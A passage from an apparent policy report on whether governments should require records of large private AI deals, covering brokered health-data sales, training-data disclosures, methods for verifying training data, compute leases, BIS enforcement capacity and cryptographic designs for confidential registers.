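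National Law Review's *The DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Rule* describes the two conditions for annual reports as alternatives, but the regulation requires both. The Justice Department expected 375 to 750 annual reports, 15 to 25 reports of rejected deals and 300 to 450 reports of suspected resale. Even the upper estimates total only about 1,200 reports a year for the whole American economy.

### Health records bought through a broker

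Suppose an AI developer wants to train a diagnostic model on an American broker's records of 50,000 American patients. The records list symptoms, test results and prescriptions, which all count as health data under DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025). The dataset is five times the rule's threshold of 10,000 people, so how the rule treats the sale depends on the buyer.

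| Buyer | Does the program allow the sale? | What the Justice Department receives |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Yes, because both parties are American | Nothing |
| French developer with no covered owners | Yes, if the contract bans resale to covered persons | Nothing, unless the broker learns of a suspected breach |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | No | A report, if the broker rejects an offer |
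| American subsidiary of the same company | Yes, unless the department has designated the subsidiary or the deal is meant to evade the rules | Nothing |

The department would learn about the sale the broker refused, but not about the three that went ahead. The American subsidiary is not allowed to pass the records to its Chinese parent, but the broker apparently has no duty under the program to find out whether it does.

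In the French case, the broker can sue if the developer breaks its promise, but it cannot see the developer's computers. The program does not require the broker to inspect them, so a broker that never asks what happened to the records may have nothing to report.

A buyer can also stay below the threshold by dividing its purchases, as it can with computing power. The department adds up data separately for each pair of seller and buyer. If the Singapore subsidiary bought records on 9,000 patients from each of six brokers, it would have records on up to 54,000 patients without reaching the threshold with any one broker. The program also prohibits deals intended to evade it, but each broker would see only an ordinary purchase.

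Penalties are high enough to matter to a broker that gets caught. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### What training-data statements reveal

Two laws require developers to publish statements about their training data, regardless of who sold it to them. California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for each general-purpose model, and the European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers of models that were on the European market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

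| Information | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data |
| Sellers | The "sources or owners" of datasets, in a high-level summary | Not for commercial licences; other private datasets by name only if publicly known |
| Quantity | Number of data points, which can be a general range | Broad size ranges for text, images and other types |
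| Personal data | Whether the datasets include it | Whether the developer trained on its users' data |
| Prices and contract terms | No | No |

The EU template is more specific about material from the internet. Developers have to list the websites they collected the most data from, generally the top 10 percent by volume. They must also disclose whether they trained on the output of other AI models, which could reveal distillation if they answer honestly.

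A developer that trained on the 50,000 health records might say in its California disclosure that it had licensed anonymised medical data from commercial suppliers, and in its European disclosure that it had used a private medical dataset from a third party. Neither description would identify the broker, the number of patients or the date of the sale. A developer that bought the records but did not train on them would have nothing to publish.

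### Licensing deals in announcements, filings and court records

The parties to the largest licences often announce them. In May 2024, OpenAI and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, announced a licence for News Corp's current and archived journalism. They did not publish the price, but the *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products, which means News Corp was taking part of its payment in model access.

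Company filings are better evidence of what data deals are worth. When Reddit prepared to list its shares in February 2024, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year for one of them. Informa, the British owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors in 2024 that it would receive an initial fee of more than $10 million from Microsoft for access to its data. None of these figures shows which models the buyers trained on the data.

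Lawsuits can expose purchases that neither side would have announced. A June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic described how the company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. These purchases would not have appeared in a list of licences, because buying a printed book does not require one. According to the ruling, Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

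The Data Security Program may lead to similar discoveries. Although it gives private individuals no right to sue, National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* describes class actions that use alleged violations to support privacy claims. If a case gets far enough, the plaintiffs may obtain the defendant's data contracts. A sale between a small broker and an unlisted developer is unlikely to be discovered in any of these ways.

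### File fingerprints, provenance records and membership tests

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the seller and buyer both sign a list of hashes at delivery, neither can easily dispute later which files were delivered. But altering a single character changes a file's hash completely, and developers routinely clean, reformat and divide data before training. Software that looks for overlapping passages can recognise an altered copy, but it cannot show who supplied the copy if the same text is available from several sources.

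Provenance records track data as it is processed. Each entry gives the source, the licence, the processing step, and hashes of the files before and after that step. An auditor can then trace a training file back to the delivery if the developer recorded every step honestly. Existing records are often poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent and often gave the wrong one for the rest.

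Without the developer's records, an outsider can try a membership test to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training set. Most such tests measure the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the text, because models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that most of the methods tested did barely better than guessing on models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. Large models are trained on many texts only once, and a text outside the training set may share many phrases with one in it. Some earlier tests succeeded because the texts outside the training set were newer, so the tests could separate the two groups by date.

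A seller can prepare a better test before handing over the data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) recommends planting random text in it. The broker could generate 1,000 meaningless reference numbers, hide one, chosen at random, in the records and keep the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the records would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting the planted number better than all the others. A negative result shows little, since the developer may have removed the number during cleaning or the model may not have memorised it. To run the test, the broker needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to text.

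### Proofs of training data

A developer willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, built on Shavit's idea of repeating parts of a training run and added cheaper checks on the data. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash from the whole dataset and uses it to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one record changes both, which makes it very hard to invent another dataset that leads to the same final model.
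2. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and gives them to a verifier, together with the data and code.
3. The verifier tests whether each copy has memorised the data that the developer claims to have just used.
4. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier repeats it and compares the resulting weights.

The third step relies on a simple calculation:

memorisation = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on the text being tested

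A record's memorisation score is the average loss minus the loss on that record. If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on a patient's record is 2.9, the score is 0.3. Choi and colleagues found that the average score for a batch of data peaks immediately after the model has trained on it and then declines. Fabricated copies of the weights do not show this pattern, and testing 1 percent of the data was enough to expose them. The new checks used about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, and repeating stretches of training takes additional computing.

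The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. The verifier can find such data only by repeating the stretch of training that used it. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, divided into 18 stretches of about 490 million. They could detect about 25 million extra tokens of computer code in one stretch, or 5 percent of its total.

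At 1,000 tokens each, the 50,000 health records would total 50 million tokens, so the verifier could probably detect them in an experiment of that size. But in a training run of 10 trillion tokens, also divided into 18 stretches, they would make up about 0.009 percent of one stretch. That is far below any share the researchers tested, and they acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method is better at confirming that a developer used the data it declared than at ruling out a small additional purchase. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the data in advance.

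The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data and check that developers had used no other dataset. Even if a developer encrypted its weights, the trust would have to decrypt them for the check, and the proposal acknowledges that developers may refuse for commercial reasons.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh later made training runs produce exactly the same results when repeated on different types of chip. Repeating a run should therefore reveal even one undeclared record, though the verifier still has to repeat the part of the training that used it.

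Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen, a system that uses cryptographic proofs to let a verifier check training without seeing the data. For an image model with 10 million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' experiment, which used a model 12 times larger, would take more than six months.

### Deletion after a contract ends

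A compute provider gets its chips back when a lease ends, but when a data licence ends, the seller may receive only a signed statement that the buyer has deleted its copies. Those copies could include backups, cleaned versions and files that an employee has saved elsewhere.

A buyer can prove that a particular device no longer holds the data. Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed a method for small devices in which a verifier sends enough random data to fill the whole memory and then asks for it back. A device that still held the old data would not have room for all the random data, so it could not return all of it. Using this method on a developer would mean filling every drive the developer owns, and there could still be a copy on a drive that the verifier didn't know about.

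Deleting the files also leaves any model already trained on them unchanged. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, along with some of the photos. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required the company to destroy the pirated book files but not the models it had trained.

A developer could instead try to remove the data's influence from the model, which researchers call unlearning. Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed that training with and without a particular record can produce the same weights, so an auditor can't prove unlearning from the weights alone. The auditor would need a trustworthy record of how the developer changed the model. If the developer retrained from scratch, a proof of training data could help, but the auditor might still miss a small dataset that the developer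 had put back.

Sellers can avoid part of the problem by never handing over the files. The broker could keep the health records on its own servers, let the developer train its model there, and close the developer's account when the contract ends. It would then have to check only what the developer took away, including the trained model, which might still be able to reproduce some of the records.

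## The arguments for and against compulsory recording

The case for requiring companies to record large private AI deals rests on four premises:

1. Such deals materially change what a developer can do.
2. Cheaper sources do not reveal them.
3. An authority with access to the record would act on it in time.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

All four have to hold. If newspapers already found every large lease, for example, a record would cost money and add nothing.

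Many supporters want controls as well as records. In a February 2026 open letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three co-signatories, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, urged the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control rented computing power. They relied on the first premise, arguing that Chinese developers train advanced models on American chips they could not buy.

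### Computing power and capability

Egan and Heim chose computing power as the thing to monitor because developers need so much of it. The computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023. ChinaTalk compares the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in large clusters with what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Several companies share those chips, but together they rent enough to have supplied a leading American developer a year ago.

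Critics, including Sara Hooker in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), reply that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving fourfold a year, which would halve the computing needed every six months.

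The spread matters for any reporting threshold. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the computing needed to match it two years later is:

10²⁵ × 0.5^(24 ÷ halving time in months)

| Halving time | Computing needed after two years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 120 |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 400 |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Nearly 1,000 |

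The last column again assumes 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed. On those assumptions, today's model would need about 3,250 chips. If the law required reports only above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take about 17 months at the fastest rate, and 47 months at the slowest, before a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model without filing a report.

Egan and Heim accept that efficiency gains may require a lower threshold and propose regular reviews. They also point out that a developer's total computing may be two to four times that of the final training run. DeepSeek's account of its V3 model illustrates both points. The final run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek's published cost left out its earlier research and experiments.

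Distillation further weakens the link between computing power and capability, because a developer can gain some of another model's abilities by training on answers bought from it, instead of doing all the computation itself. ChinaTalk concedes that China's lag in capability is probably smaller than its lag in computing power, partly for this reason, but adds that a company still needs chips to serve a distilled or stolen model to many users. Distillation also usually starts with a purchase of model access, so the objection is partly a reason to record those purchases too. A price threshold designed for chip leases would miss most of them, because a hundred million exchanges might cost only $2 million.

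The first premise therefore holds for developers who want to lead or to serve a large public. It is much weaker as a claim that some fixed number of operations separates dangerous models from safe ones.

### What lenders, auditors and reporters already find

Opponents of a register can point to many deals that became public without one. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited two in their letter. In December 2025 Barron's reported that Tencent had gained access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If those chips were B200s, their aggregate TPP was 540 million, 45 times the threshold in the remote access rule. The Financial Times had also found that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under American trade restrictions, was using restricted Nvidia chips through cloud companies.

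However, the people who find such deals do not work for the authorities. Nscale's lender had the company investigate ByteDance to protect a loan. Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and they owe their clients confidentiality. Reporters publish what they learn, but they depend on someone willing to talk, often many months after the chips were first used.

Even basic counts of data centers were uncertain when Egan and Heim made their proposal. They cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, and nobody knew how many contained AI chips. Satellite surveys have since improved the count of buildings, but they haven't improved the count of tenants.

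A register would add the most information about ordinary leases, where neither party has much to hide and which no newspaper covers. An authority needs records of these leases to calculate totals or notice that one customer has divided its purchases. A register might not reveal the deals that reporters now uncover, because companies that want to hide a lease may not file a report.

Cloud companies' existing records are also a cheaper source than a new register. Egan and Heim argue that these companies already know about their very large orders, because a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars usually has to negotiate with a sales team. The government has no general right to see those records, but it could create that right without building a database. The second premise therefore supports compulsory access to records more clearly than it supports compulsory filing.

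### Whether an authority would act in time

In the United States, BIS would be the most likely authority to keep or request the records. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 puts the average processing time for export licences at 62 days in calendar 2025, up from 60 the year before. BIS notes that this is well below the 90 days the law allows, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Its critics instead compare it with the fiscal 2023 average of 38 days. BIS also handled fewer applications in 2025, about 30,500, compared with nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023 according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

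The official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so an application still pending after a year does not raise it. Some had been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). In its survey, 56 percent of companies said comparable licences used to take one to three months. Only 30 percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. Chip companies reported waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada and Japan. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found waits far longer than the 2023 average, though its respondents exported mostly semiconductor products. These findings all come from exporters, who want faster approvals.

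Slow decisions hold up licence applicants, but after a transaction report the customer can use the chips while officials review it. An average licence decision would use up 62 of the 78 days that existing foreign data centers had between BIS's December guidance and their February deadline, and a 76-day decision would leave two days. The developer with 5,000 H100s in the earlier test case needs about 58 days to reach the EU's threshold, so if BIS took as long to assess a report as it takes to decide on a licence, the model would be finished before the assessment.

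BIS also inspects goods abroad. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, an average of about 25 per country, across all the products it controls. Only 54 took place before shipment. Embassy-based officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks. As in the Megaspeed case, inspectors could count the servers without learning who rents them.

Whether BIS has enough staff is disputed. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20 percent of its staff, and asked BIS how many of its own employees had left. BIS says it is greatly increasing its enforcement staff in 2026. BIS (2025) requested $239 million for its defence-related work in fiscal year 2026, about twice the 2024 amount. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found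 that BIS had not done long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025). BIS officials blamed unpredictable budgets.

The workload would depend heavily on the reporting threshold. King's upper limit for computing power available to rent was 9 million H100-equivalents. Renting all of it in one-year leases of 5,000 chips would produce 1,800 leases a year, while 90-day leases of 320 chips would produce about 114,000, nearly four times the number of licence applications BIS processed in 2025. Software could match most of these reports, but officials would still have to follow up the discrepancies.

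More staff would not help if political leaders told them to leave a case alone. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the growing use of export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. The government published and then abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks of issuing it. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Warren wrote that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023, and cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. ChinaTalk doubts the enforcement of the remote access rule partly because, by its account, a week after the rule came out President Trump pressed Nvidia's board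 to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive.

BIS's enforcement figures are the best evidence for compulsory recording. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in such cases can use records that nobody examined when the goods were shipped. Records can also outlast a change of policy, so an official appointed in 2029 could investigate a lease signed in 2027.

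Penalties also affect whether companies report honestly. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and many banks ignored those duties. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

The third premise is easier to defend for punishment than for prevention. BIS has built large cases after the fact, but its processing times give little reason to think it would notice an ordinary lease report and intervene within weeks.

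### Trade secrets, privacy, compliance and displacement

The fourth premise is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of the benefit. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much the remote access rule could delay Chinese developers assumes that the government stops some leases, and recording a lease would not delay anyone by itself.

One argument against compulsory recording is that it could expose a developer's plans to competitors. A competitor that knew the size, start date and chip type of a lease could estimate when the developer would train its next model and how large the model might be, and could bid for the same capacity. Allison and Triolo expected other European countries and Japan to share the French experts' worries about trade secrets and privacy. They compared the proposed cloud reports with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that helps US courts obtain data from overseas servers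 and caused a political backlash in France.

A government database would also attract thieves. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read company announcements before publication. The SEC later alleged that traders had used the information to make more than $4 million. A compute register would be useful to spies as well as traders, particularly if it listed each cluster's address.

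The loss of privacy for individuals depends on how much information the provider has to collect. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the dates of birth, home addresses and identity numbers of a customer's owners and key personnel. Their scheme would not require a provider to read the customer's code or data. They warn that rules that went much further would provoke the industry, and cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as an example of how such conflicts develop.

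Not all of the industry has resisted. Microsoft has called for know-your-customer checks on advanced AI computing, which large cloud companies can afford more easily than their smaller rivals. If a thorough check cost $20,000, it would add about 0.02 percent to the price of a $110 million lease but more than 11 percent to a $175,000 lease. Financial institutions, which have to check customers of every size, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden for compute because their threshold would cover only a few customers. The lower thresholds needed to catch divided leases would cover more customers and increase that burden.

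Uncertain rules burden harmless trade too. National Law Review says the remote access rule is 132 pages long. Another part of the rule tightens checks on companies that order chips from foreign factories. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that this led TSMC and Samsung to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually, but the customers have to wait.

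Customers might also move to suppliers that the rules don't cover. Egan and Heim feared that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would leave American providers. Allison and Triolo added that European politicians who want to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies could use the reporting duty to argue their case. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of a $180 billion worldwide market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, so even a modest shift would be expensive for them.

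How easily customers could avoid the duty to report depends on what triggers it. If it applied only to American providers, Tencent could rent from a foreign company, as it did from Japan's Datasection. The remote access rule applies to the chips, so a customer could not avoid it by moving from Oracle to a Norwegian neocloud. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States or the few chips outside American control.

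The commercial loss would probably be small for the American industry as a whole but large for some providers. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that large Chinese cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity overseas by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. The United States alone is expected to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026. But a neocloud that depends on one Chinese customer as heavily as Nscale did in 2025 could lose most of its revenue.

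### Four ways to keep the record

Much of the fourth premise depends on who can read the record and when.

| Design | Who can read it | Premise it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Anyone | The second, because outsiders can find and check deals | Exposes trade secrets |
| Confidential repository | The authority | The third, because officials can compare deals as reports arrive | Concentrates secrets in one database |
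| Records kept by providers | The authority, on request | The fourth, because most files stay where they are | Officials have to know whom to ask |
| Sealed commitments | Nobody until a dispute | The fourth, because the authority holds no readable terms | Officials cannot act early |

None of these designs affects whether the first premise is true, though a government can lower the size threshold for any of them.

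A public register would also help with the third premise if the authority were slow or unwilling to act. The applications for 1.12 million H200s that BIS returned without action became known only because the House of Representatives disclosed them. With a public register, researchers and competitors could notice such requests themselves. Publishing only the parties and a broad size range, several months late, would protect some secrets, but an expert might still work out the withheld details from power use or company accounts.

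A confidential repository would let officials add up one customer's leases from several providers, as regulators do with swaps. It would be more useful to an authority with enough analysts than to one that already has a backlog. Allison and Triolo suggest an international version in which developers report to their own governments, which then share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would confirm that the developer had reported, without routinely sending Washington the details of foreign training runs. This would address French concerns about sovereignty, but each government would have to trust the others to collect honest reports.

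Egan and Heim prefer to leave most records with the provider, which would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile. Under the remote access rule, exporters are likewise expected to keep evidence of a data center's customer checks. Leaving records with providers is cheap, but no single provider can detect a training run divided among several. Egan and Heim therefore suggest that providers compare customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists have in common. Because competitors who share customer information may breach antitrust law, Egan and Heim also want the Justice Department and the FTC to publish guidance.

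Sealed commitments would hide the terms even from the authority. The provider and customer would write down the terms, add a long random number, calculate a hash of the whole text, sign it and file only the hash. In a dispute, they would hand over the text and the random number, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that neither had changed since the filing date. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the terms by hashing guesses until one matches. Without it, someone who had narrowed the deal to 100 possible customers, at most 100,000 chips and a start date within a given year would have 3.65 billion combinations to try, which a modern chip could do in seconds.

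Another kind of commitment, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen described in 1991, would even let an authority add up leases without reading them. For a lease of x chip-hours and a secret random number r, the parties would file:

C = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and the parties do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. Multiplying two filings adds the hidden quantities:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

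The developer that rented 750 H100s from each of five providers for 90 days has five leases of 1.62 million chip-hours each. The authority could multiply the five filings and require the developer to reveal only the total, 8.1 million chip-hours, which exceeds the EU's threshold. To do this, the authority would have to know that all five filings came from the same developer, so each would need a visible customer code.

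A sealed report can still be false, and if the parties file nothing, there is no report to open later. The law would also have to punish anyone who refused to reveal the terms or claimed to have lost the random number. Sealed filings are therefore better suited to settling later disputes about what two companies agreed than to discovering a lease while the chips are running.

A government could set different recording rules for leases of different sizes. It might require confidential reports for leases above 10²⁴ FLOP, let providers keep their own records of smaller ones, and publish only national totals. This would spare small providers most of the paperwork and leave less data in the central database to steal. An authority would still have to be willing to ask a provider for its files when the reported total looked wrong.
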